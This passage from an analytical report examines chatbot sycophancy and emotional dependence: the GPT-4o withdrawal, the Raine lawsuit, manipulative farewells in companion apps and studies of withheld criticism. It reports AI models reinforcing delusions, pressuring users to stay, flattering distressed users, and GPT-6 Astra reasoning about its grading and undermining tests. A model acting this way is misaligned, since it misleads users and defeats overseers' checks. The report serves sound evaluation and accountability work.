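There is less evidence that sycophancy in particular contributed to these delusions than that chatbots in general did. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but chatbots were also gaining users, doctors were becoming more likely to ask about them, and the records identify ChatGPT in only 15 cases. The emails to Altman are more closely tied in time to a sycophantic model, since they arrived in the month of the update that OpenAI later restored despite its sycophancy, but this too is only a correlation in time.

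Replaying the same conversations to different models is a better test because the user's words stay fixed. When Moore, Mock and colleagues did this, GPT-4o produced delusional replies 50.3% of the time and the later GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time. So a chatbot does not have to agree with a delusional user, and developers have some control over whether it does. The rate in the original transcripts was 86.2%. Much of the drop from there to 50.3% occurred because the researchers had chosen those transcripts for being harmful, so only the replayed rates can be fairly compared with each other.

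The same tests suggest that sycophancy is only part of the explanation. As the researchers gave the model more of the earlier messages, delusional and relationship-building replies became more common and the model discouraged harm less often, but sycophancy did not clearly change. A chatbot that claims to be conscious or in love may draw someone deeper into a delusion without flattering them. A chatbot trained to flatter less could still lose its safeguards in a conversation of several hundred messages.

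## Emotional dependence and the withdrawal of GPT-4o

A chatbot can harm people who hold no false beliefs if they come to rely on it so much that the rest of their lives suffers. Neither heavy use nor fondness is enough to show that this has happened. A programmer may talk to ChatGPT all day without becoming attached to it. Someone who is fond of a chatbot may open it only once a week and be able to give it up easily.

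### How researchers measure dependence

Use is the easiest thing to measure, because companies automatically record minutes and messages. Attachment is a feeling towards the chatbot, so researchers usually ask users about it, for instance whether they agree with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend". They can also use software to search conversations for affection or pet names.

Emotional dependence is harder to detect because it involves what happens when people try to cut down and whether the chatbot has replaced anyone in their lives. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire and average the answers into a score, which will be too low for people who don't notice their reliance or are ashamed of it. OpenAI estimated from users' messages to ChatGPT that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of emotional reliance, but those messages may reveal little about whom the users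 have stopped seeing.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab examined use, attachment and dependence in two linked studies. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, first studied existing ChatGPT users. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to bring out more emotion than typing. They compared a random sample of the mode's users with "power users", each of whom had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

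In November 2024, 4,076 people, including 1,743 power users, answered a short survey that popped up on the ChatGPT website. Power users and other users gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to talking in person. People chose whether to answer, so those with strong feelings about ChatGPT may be overrepresented. The survey also missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone.

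The conversations give a better idea of how unevenly attachment is spread. Software checked more than 3 million of them for emotional signs, such as seeking support or expressing affection, without anyone reading them. Most power users rarely or never showed most of these signs, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

Phang and colleagues also tracked power users over about three months. Emotional signs mostly stayed level or became less common, though they increased in a minority. This counts against the idea that heavy use steadily deepens attachment in most people. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether the increases were caused by ChatGPT's behaviour or by something in the person's life, such as a bereavement.

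### The four-week experiment

To get closer to causes, the researchers ran a 28-day experiment. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished and received $100 each. Participants had to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day and could use it for longer if they wished. The researchers assigned two things at random:

- The form of conversation was text, a voice with a distant and professional manner, or a voice with a more engaging manner.
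- The daily task was to discuss a set personal topic, such as a treasured memory, to discuss a set practical topic, such as budgeting, or to talk about anything.

The study divided participants into nine groups of about 109 people each. The researchers did not randomize how long people used ChatGPT, and no group went without a chatbot.

Questionnaires covered loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. By the end, participants were on average less lonely but also socialized less. The study had no chatbot-free group, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any that developed before then.

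Accounts of the trial differ on whether the randomly assigned conditions had any effect. According to Phang and colleagues, voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who had spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. But *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the trial's full report, states in its abstract that the conditions had no significant effects. The second conclusion is safer. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and those assigned to voice used it for longer. Comparing only people with equal time therefore partly undoes the randomization, because someone who types to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day may differ from someone who talks to one for 20 minutes.

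The trial's closest test of whether a warmer manner makes people dependent was its comparison of the two voices. The engaging voice expressed more affection than the neutral one, but participants did not clearly express more in return. This is modest evidence that warmth does little harm to a typical user over a month. The trial could easily have missed a rare harm, because if one person in 100 became dependent, each group would contain only about one such person. Most participants also used the chatbot for little more than the daily minimum, and Phang and colleagues warn that 28 days may be too short for meaningful changes. One of their exploratory results points the other way, since the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users.

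### Why the heaviest users had worse outcomes

The trial's most consistent finding was that the heaviest chatbot users socialized less by the end and became more emotionally dependent. The trial did not randomly assign how much time people spent with the chatbot. The correlation between time spent and change in socializing was about −0.22, so differences in use accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in that change between people.

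Heavy use could have caused these changes, since time spent with a chatbot can replace time with friends. The reverse is also possible. Participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, though this correlation was only −0.09. Another event could also have caused both. For example, a person whose relationship ends in the second week may see fewer people and talk more to a chatbot, but might have withdrawn just as much without the chatbot.

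The researchers still found a link between heavy use and less socializing after adjusting for how much people had socialized at the start. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because the heaviest users began with fewer social contacts, but the adjustment cannot account for what happened to people during the month. The scores are also hard to interpret because people who give extreme answers once tend to give more ordinary ones later, whatever they do in between. This could explain why the least sociable participants tended to become slightly more sociable even though they used ChatGPT more.

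More than 60% of the people recruited did not finish, which adds further uncertainty. If those who felt worse were more likely to quit, the trial understated the harm. A stronger experiment would randomize the amount of use, for example by asking some heavy users to stop for a month. It would also include people who did not use a chatbot, which Phang and colleagues say they would add if they repeated the trial.

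### Replika and other companion apps

ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people treat as a friend. Companion apps such as Replika sell friendship, romance or emotional support as their product, so dependence is a more obvious risk with them.

In earlier work, the business researcher Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion can also relieve loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In one of their studies, 314 people talked to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. These findings are compatible with the trial's findings about heavy users, since 15 minutes a day may comfort someone who would become isolated by using a companion for several hours a day. The study also lasted only a week, so it can't show what happens after a year.

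In an early case of a company taking away something its users were attached to, Replika removed its app's erotic role-play feature, and users reported reactions resembling grief (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*). Grief is a sign of attachment, but it doesn't show that the attachment was harmful, because people also grieve for relationships that did them good.

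Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so their owners gain when users stay longer. De Freitas and his co-authors tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They sent each app 200 goodbyes, each after a short chat in which GPT-4o wrote the user's messages. Two people then judged whether each reply tried to manipulate the user into staying. In the five apps other than Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies did.

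| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, or hinted at something the user would miss. About one manipulative reply in eight used the language of physical restraint.

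De Freitas and colleagues think the companies' aims explain the pattern, noting that Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. That is plausible, but six apps are too few to establish it, and we can't tell from the replies alone whether a company trained its chatbot to keep people talking. The researchers chatted with popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and some of these characters may be scripted to be clingy, though a company that promotes them still benefits from the clinginess.

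The researchers then tested these tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
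| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hinting at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

De Freitas and colleagues report this as an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, though the average message counts give a figure closer to 16. These multiples sound dramatic because people who received an ordinary farewell hardly stayed at all. The largest effect on time was about 80 seconds, roughly six times as long as after an ordinary farewell.

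The reasons people stayed are more worrying than how long they stayed. Curiosity kept them talking after the hint, and anger prompted extra messages after all the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the effect. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back to a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, but an engagement metric would count their messages as a success.

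Participants in the experiment had a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so it shows that a chatbot can delay a user's departure but not that it can make the user dependent. The result may not apply well to users with months of history, who could be easier to keep in a conversation or quicker to recognize the tactic. In a further experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others. This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid such farewells, but only if they measure more than session length.

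### The Raine lawsuit

The best-known legal case about reliance on a chatbot concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

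According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it encouraged those thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They also accuse OpenAI of putting profit ahead of children's safety and failing to warn parents of known dangers. Bloomberg Government reports a further allegation that the company had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

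OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its court response, described by Thubron in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product and points out that its terms forbid asking for advice on suicide or self-harm. According to the company, Adam told ChatGPT that he first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and that a higher dose of medication had worsened his depression. OpenAI also says the complaint quotes selectively from the conversations. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work.

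Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts would not show whether ChatGPT made things worse, just as an earlier diagnosis does not show this for people with delusions. His parents say the chatbot turned him away from his family, which would mean it helped to isolate him. OpenAI says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him. If so, he may have relied on it partly because nobody else responded. Both could have happened at different times. The logs in OpenAI's filing are sealed, so outsiders cannot check.

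The suit is still at an early stage. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that it and other cases against OpenAI, 13 in all, proceed together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July, that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. In August, Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

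### The first removal of GPT-4o

The withdrawal of GPT-4o offers evidence on whether a company can take away a model that some users depend on. There were good reasons to replace GPT-4o, which reinforced delusions far more often in tests than a later model did.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and users protested at once. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, says the reversal came a few days after the launch. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o".

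OpenAI restored the model only for paying customers. Altman said the company would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it. Under that rule, a model stays available as long as enough people want it, even if some of them want it because they depend on it.

### Why users wanted it back

Some protesters loved the model. One wrote that any model could say it loved them, but "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that the newer models were less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. Such opposition would be a small example of Clarke's route to lock-in through dependency.

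The protesters' posts suggest more varied motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found signs of attachment to the model in 402 of them (27%). Other users had practical complaints. They had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it, and some found GPT-5 less creative. Paying customers also objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of tool without asking.

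Some users described GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one user who said it gave "vital support" to people with chronic illness, disabilities or neurodivergence. The clinical psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially excluded or neurodivergent people practise social skills. Relying on a chatbot in this way may be no more harmful than relying on a hearing aid, but withdrawing it suddenly still hurts the people who rely on it.

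Users also objected to OpenAI's conduct. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by their main theme. Slightly more posts were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company (15.3%) than about experiences with the model itself (14.9%).

These figures don't measure what share of GPT-4o's users depended on it. A protest attracts the people who care most, and some of them post many times. But people may be more willing to complain publicly about effects on their work than to admit they miss a chatbot, so 27% could understate how common attachment was even among the protesters.

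### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Newer models now let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

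OpenAI did not say what total the 0.1% refers to. Quiroz-Gutierrez applied it to an estimated 100 million daily users, which gives about 100,000 people. It would give 800,000 if applied to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. The share is low partly because OpenAI decided in August to offer the model only to paying customers, so it must have been higher among the people who could still choose the model.

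After the first protest, Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), but OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement only 15 days ahead. When it retired two other models later in 2026, it gave 30 days' notice for one and 90 for the other. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

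The retirement shows that attached users could delay the model's removal by about six months but could not prevent it. The retirement is weaker evidence that a company will withdraw a popular product because it is harmful. OpenAI's stated reasons were low use and better replacements, and by then it had few customers to lose. The August removal was a harder test of the company's willingness because many more people were still using the model, and OpenAI backed down within days.

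OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to outside developers through the API, which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models. Some users tried to build their own versions this way before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. For them, the change may have made the relationship less convenient without ending it, at least while API access lasted.

Three days before GPT-4o's retirement, Johnson predicted that healthy users would cope but that the most attached might grieve as they would for a friend, because they were "losing their support system". John Jacquez said the earlier switch to GPT-5 helped him start to doubt the chatbot that had fed his delusions. But a cooler reply might have felt like abandonment to someone who used GPT-4o mainly for comfort.

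## What developers changed, and how sycophantic later models are

After the rollback, OpenAI said on 29 April 2025 that it would adjust its training methods and system prompts to steer ChatGPT away from sycophancy, and add guardrails to make it more honest. Three days later, it promised sycophancy tests and the power to block a launch. It also said it would improve its A/B tests and give more weight to the views of staff who try out a model by hand. Personal advice, which had not been a primary focus, would become a bigger part of its safety work.

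### Training GPT-5 against sycophancy

OpenAI released GPT-5, the first major model after these promises, on 7 August 2025. It includes a fast model for most questions and a "thinking" model for harder ones. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, OpenAI explains that a system prompt is easy to change but affects answers less than further training does. It therefore changed GPT-5's training, scoring the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and using the score as a reward signal.

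OpenAI then compared GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o. It gave the models a fixed set of messages that might draw out a sycophantic answer, and checked a random sample of the fast model's responses to real users in early A/B tests.

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5, fast model | GPT-5, thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed messages | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| Sycophancy in real use | baseline | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users | not given |

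The fast model's score on the prepared messages was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, which is close to the fall in real use, so the improvement was probably not limited to those messages. But OpenAI called the real-use figures preliminary, and it did not explain what a score of 0.145 means or what made a response count as sycophantic. The comparison also leaves out HH, the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

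OpenAI has disclosed less about how it now uses ratings. It is unclear whether thumbs-up data still serves as a reward, or whether OpenAI gave long-term satisfaction the heavy weight it promised. User preferences still influence GPT-5's router, which decides which model answers each message. OpenAI trains the router on signals that include which responses users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. The router can only choose between existing models, so training it on approval is much less likely to produce flattery than training the chatbot itself that way.

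### New safety tests and the power to block a launch

When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had no reliable benchmark for emotional dependence, which it called important but apparently rare and therefore hard to measure. It updated the model on 3 October after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two new tests, one for encouraging emotional reliance and one for responding badly to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI placed them among its tests for disallowed content, alongside hate and self-harm.

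The October model scored far higher than the August model on both tests, but the tests favoured it because OpenAI had built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model will usually score better on such a test even if it makes just as many mistakes overall, because its worst mistakes may be in other cases.

By 2026, models scored so well on some of the fixed tests that the results no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes tests in which another AI system plays a difficult user over a long conversation. The simulated user reacts to each reply, so the conversation can go wrong in ways that a fixed script would not allow. OpenAI checks every reply in these conversations against its policies, but only the last reply in its standard tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the April 2025 release, reviewed the results in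 *GPT 5.5* and saw no improvement on the measures for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the new model in its August 2026 update did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate why the two results disagreed.

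The decision resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also had a warning from one source and reassuring results from live use. The reassuring results in 2026 were much better evidence of safety, because they came from a count of undesirable responses rather than from people who liked the model. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, so a worse score does not necessarily mean more harm in ordinary use. Even so, Mowshowitz had asked after the 2025 rollback that OpenAI find the reason for a warning before launching, and OpenAI did not do so in 2026.

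OpenAI has introduced stricter checks on behaviour other than sycophancy. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely inside the company. OpenAI added these tests after a security incident, and they deal mainly with AI agents that might exceed their permissions. The tests show that OpenAI can make a behavioural test binding, but not that it would hold back a popular chatbot for flattering people.

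### Breaks, parental alerts and teenage users

OpenAI also added safeguards that do not depend on the chatbot giving better answers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025, ChatGPT was encouraging users to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI had begun searching conversations for discussion of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive an alert if a child indicated plans for self-harm. The company planned to start verifying ages in December and to give teenagers a more restrictive model.

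By August 2026, OpenAI was training its models not to engage in romantic role-play with teenagers or present themselves as a substitute for real relationships. It also published its first tests specific to users under 18. GPT-5.6 performed about as well on these tests as the GPT-5.5 models.

A month later, OpenAI reported better results for GPT-6 Astra in all six areas it tested for teenagers, including emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI had built the safeguards for teenagers into the model's later training. It also set a rule that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

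These protections work only when OpenAI knows or correctly guesses that a user is under 18. The tests examine only what the model writes, so they cannot show whether a reminder to take a break leads anyone to stop.

### Independent comparisons of GPT-5 and GPT-4o

OpenAI designed most of these tests itself, and outsiders have little to check them against. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of whether chatbots reinforce delusions, very little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. The audit also cites an accusation by Adam Raine's parents, in legal filings against the company, that OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 was badly inadequate.

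The available independent comparisons mostly favour GPT-5. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory involved, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems. It gave advice suited to a particular condition, such as depression or an eating disorder, rather than just recommending a crisis line. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on emotional dependence also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

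Vasan found an important weakness in GPT-5, which could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company had made its safeguards in long conversations more reliable. OpenAI's later simulated conversations address the problem more directly than its fixed tests did. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tested a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations. The model did considerably better than its predecessor on difficult cases in which no single message revealed the danger, though OpenAI again ran the tests itself.

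Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed delusional conversations and found that GPT-5.4 produced delusional replies less than a third as often as GPT-4o, which supports the view that OpenAI's later models are safer. But a model could get better at recognising a crisis and refusing to support a delusion, and still flatter people who ask about everyday matters such as a business plan or an argument with a friend.

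### A rise and fall across Gemini models

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight of Google's Gemini models, spanning three generations, with 350 prompts designed to draw out sycophancy. Some prompts contained false claims, some asked for approval of bad behaviour, and others demanded praise. He collected 8,830 responses between October 2025 and January 2026, and an AI judge scored each from 1 (neutral or suitably critical) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

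The table gives the averages when the models had no added instruction to resist flattery. The last column compares only the Flash models, because Keough tested a Pro model in the second and third generations but not in the first.

| Gemini generation | All models, all prompts | Flash model, demands for praise |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.90 | 2.77 |
| 2.5 | 2.64 | 3.66 |
| 3.0 | 2.01 | 2.64 |

Sycophancy rose sharply in Gemini's 2.5 generation and then returned to about its earlier level. On demands for praise, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.15, the worst result of any model. The Gemini 3.0 Pro models scored 3.19 and 3.29, still higher than either Gemini 2.0 model. Newer or more capable models were therefore not always less sycophantic. Keough suggests that RLHF taught the models to affirm users, but he tested only their answers and could not see what Google had changed in training.

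The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the eight models tested and received the lowest overall sycophancy score. Keough looked for favouritism and found none. The judge scored its own generation slightly more harshly than the others, and a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave lower scores on average. The human check was weaker because the five raters were Keough and people close to him, including three relatives. The rise and fall between generations is therefore better supported than the exact ranking of the models.

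A short instruction to challenge false claims and put honesty before agreement cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, and the score for demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. A longer procedure that required the model to check facts and decide on a position before answering helped less, with an average of 1.42. These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's view that system prompts have a limited effect. One explanation is that Keough's prompts were blatant attempts to extract agreement, which his instruction was written to prevent. A user's gradual drift into a false belief over several weeks would be harder to address this way.

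### Honest opinions withheld from users

Chatbots can also flatter people by withholding criticism. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared how seven models judged a person's actions with what they told that person. The researchers first gave each model a Reddit post about a personal conflict, asked it in five different wordings to comment on the narrator's actions, and took the majority verdict. Then they sent the same post as though the user had written it. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, classified the verdicts and agreed well with human raters on a sample.

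All seven models often found the narrator at fault without telling the user. The final column below, calculated from the paper's figures for 200 posts, shows how often each model told users they were wrong.

| Model | Found the narrator at fault | Withheld that verdict from the user | Told the user they were at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 27.7% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 40.6% | 43.5% |
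| Llama 3.3 | 87.5% | 46.3% | 47.5% |

The ranking depends on the column. Llama withheld a larger share of its criticism than GPT-5 did, but still criticised users slightly more often, because it had judged the narrators more harshly to begin with. A model that approved of everyone would have no criticism to withhold, so it would look perfect in the middle column.

GPT-5 had the second-highest rate of withheld criticism, worse than GPT-4o. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, because OpenAI scored the answers themselves, whereas Li and colleagues measured how much a model's verdict changed when it was talking to the person concerned.

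The difference between the two verdicts probably overstates how much the models flatter users. The researchers asked for an evaluation in the first case but sent only the post in the second, so some models may have withheld judgment partly because they weren't asked for it. The next part of the experiment avoids this problem because it compares only replies to users.

When the system prompt said that the user had recently been feeling a particular emotion, the models withheld criticism more often. Loneliness had the largest average effect, an increase of 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3. Even joy added 7.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points. Claude changed little in response to the system prompt, but withheld criticism 16 points more often when users themselves mentioned that they were distressed.

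On a second set of 400 posts, which contained unpopular opinions, the models seldom switched from disagreement to full agreement. When users were unhappy or angry, the models tended to stop taking a position, for instance by discussing a broader and safer topic. Li and colleagues call this "evasive sycophancy". Anger made GPT-4o 63 percentage points more likely to retreat from disagreement in this way, but that figure is based on only about 38 posts.

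Avoiding a verdict can be tactful, and a lonely person may want company more than criticism. Li and colleagues allowed for this by classifying replies by their position and ignoring tone, so a kind reply that disagreed would not count as sycophantic. Their results suggest that users get less honest feedback when they are unhappy, which may be when they need it most.

### What the scores can be compared with

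The scores from these tests cannot be put on one scale. OpenAI's 0.052, Keough's 2.01 and a withheld-criticism rate of 40.6% measure different things, using different prompts and judges. Comparisons within a single test are safer. Sycophancy fell from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on OpenAI's measure but rose on the one used by Li and colleagues. For Gemini, it rose and then fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld the least criticism of the seven models, but the researchers tested no earlier Claude model, so this result does not show whether Anthropic's models have improved.

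The independent tests, by Keough and by Li's group, also covered only models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The company publishes its own figures, but it warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with recent ones because its policies, test questions and automated graders change over time.

Batzner and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that researchers have not agreed on what they are measuring. They identify five common methods:

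- describing the user, such as by profession, to see whether the model adjusts its answer
- asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer
- putting misleading words in a question
- making a false statement about an image
- asking another AI model to label the responses.

Each can measure something other than flattery. A model that adjusts to the user's profession may be personalising its answer sensibly, and one that abandons a correct answer may be unreliable. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the behaviour as sycophantic. They recommend terms such as "agreeableness bias" for tests without this evidence, because sycophancy implies an attempt to win someone's approval.

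The objection applies to the scores from OpenAI, Keough, and Li's group, which do not measure how recipients perceived the answers. But researchers who relied on perception alone would miss the most convincing flattery, because users don't notice it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many participants thought a sycophantic chatbot was objective and fair.

Some users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Users tested the chatbot by proposing bad ideas, comparing it with other chatbots or pretending to be someone else. One person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT 5 agreed with everything and supplied frightening illness statistics without question.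 Another said it had endorsed deliberately weak start-up plans.

These complaints show that users still experienced sycophancy with GPT-5, but they cannot show how common it was, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words related to flattery. Users' memories also varied. One recalled the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective, with the trouble starting only after May. Noshin and colleagues also found that some people wanted affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, and they argue that developers should not try to remove sycophancy entirely. That seems right for emotional support, but a chatbot can comfort a person without endorsing a false belief.

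### How a sycophancy test can become a proxy

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to get a better sycophancy score, so that score became another proxy, with the same potential problem as thumbs-up ratings. If the grader recognises obvious praise more easily than subtle agreement, the model could learn to replace the praise with subtle agreement.

An example with invented numbers shows how a large improvement on a test could conceal a modest one in practice. Suppose GPT-4o gives 100 sycophantic replies, 60 with open praise and 40 that quietly accept the user's version of events. The grader catches 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, 62 in all. After training, the new model gives only 10 replies with open praise but 60 that quietly accept the user's version, and the grader catches 21. The measured number has fallen by 66%, but the true number has fallen by only 30%, from 100 to 70.

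In one example of the subtler behaviour that Keough found, a user wanted to claim 90% of a house as a home office for tax purposes. The model declined to support the claim but said it could "absolutely validate the spirit of your protest". In 1,658 responses, or 19% of the total, the judge recorded a refusal but gave a sycophancy score of at least 3 out of 5. A developer who checked only for refusals would have missed the sycophancy in all of these. However, Keough did not train any models, so he has not shown that training against open praise causes this kind of reply.

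*GPT-5s Are Alive*, a blog post on the GPT-5 system card, argues that training a model not to be caught flattering people may teach it to flatter them without their noticing, which would be more dangerous. The post still calls GPT-5's change a large short-term improvement because GPT-4o's flattery was so extreme, but it argues against relying on this approach as models become more capable.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models take account of how they will be graded. In its broader alignment testing, OpenAI found cases in which GPT-6 Astra reasoned about its grading or monitoring while working out its response, then acted in a way that undermined the purpose of the test. These cases do not establish that Astra hides sycophancy, but they make a good score on any known test less reassuring.

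The best evidence that GPT-5 improved beyond the questions OpenAI had prepared is that its sycophancy score fell in real use and outside researchers saw better responses to people in crisis. But if OpenAI used the same grader in training and to score real use, the real-use score would miss whatever sycophancy the grader missed in training. The outside comparisons avoid that problem but mostly concern mental health, so they don't show how much subtle everyday flattery has declined.

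### The "Code Orange" memo and the return of warmth

Soon after making GPT-5 safer, OpenAI came under commercial pressure to make it friendlier. Some users found the new model cold, and those attached to GPT-4o protested. In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become more like a friend again. Customers could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

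That month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the message told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo with the company's goals, one of which was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

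OpenAI also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. This would lift a ban on adult content that it had imposed on outside developers in 2021, after staff debated Replika and emotional manipulation. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI then, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being.

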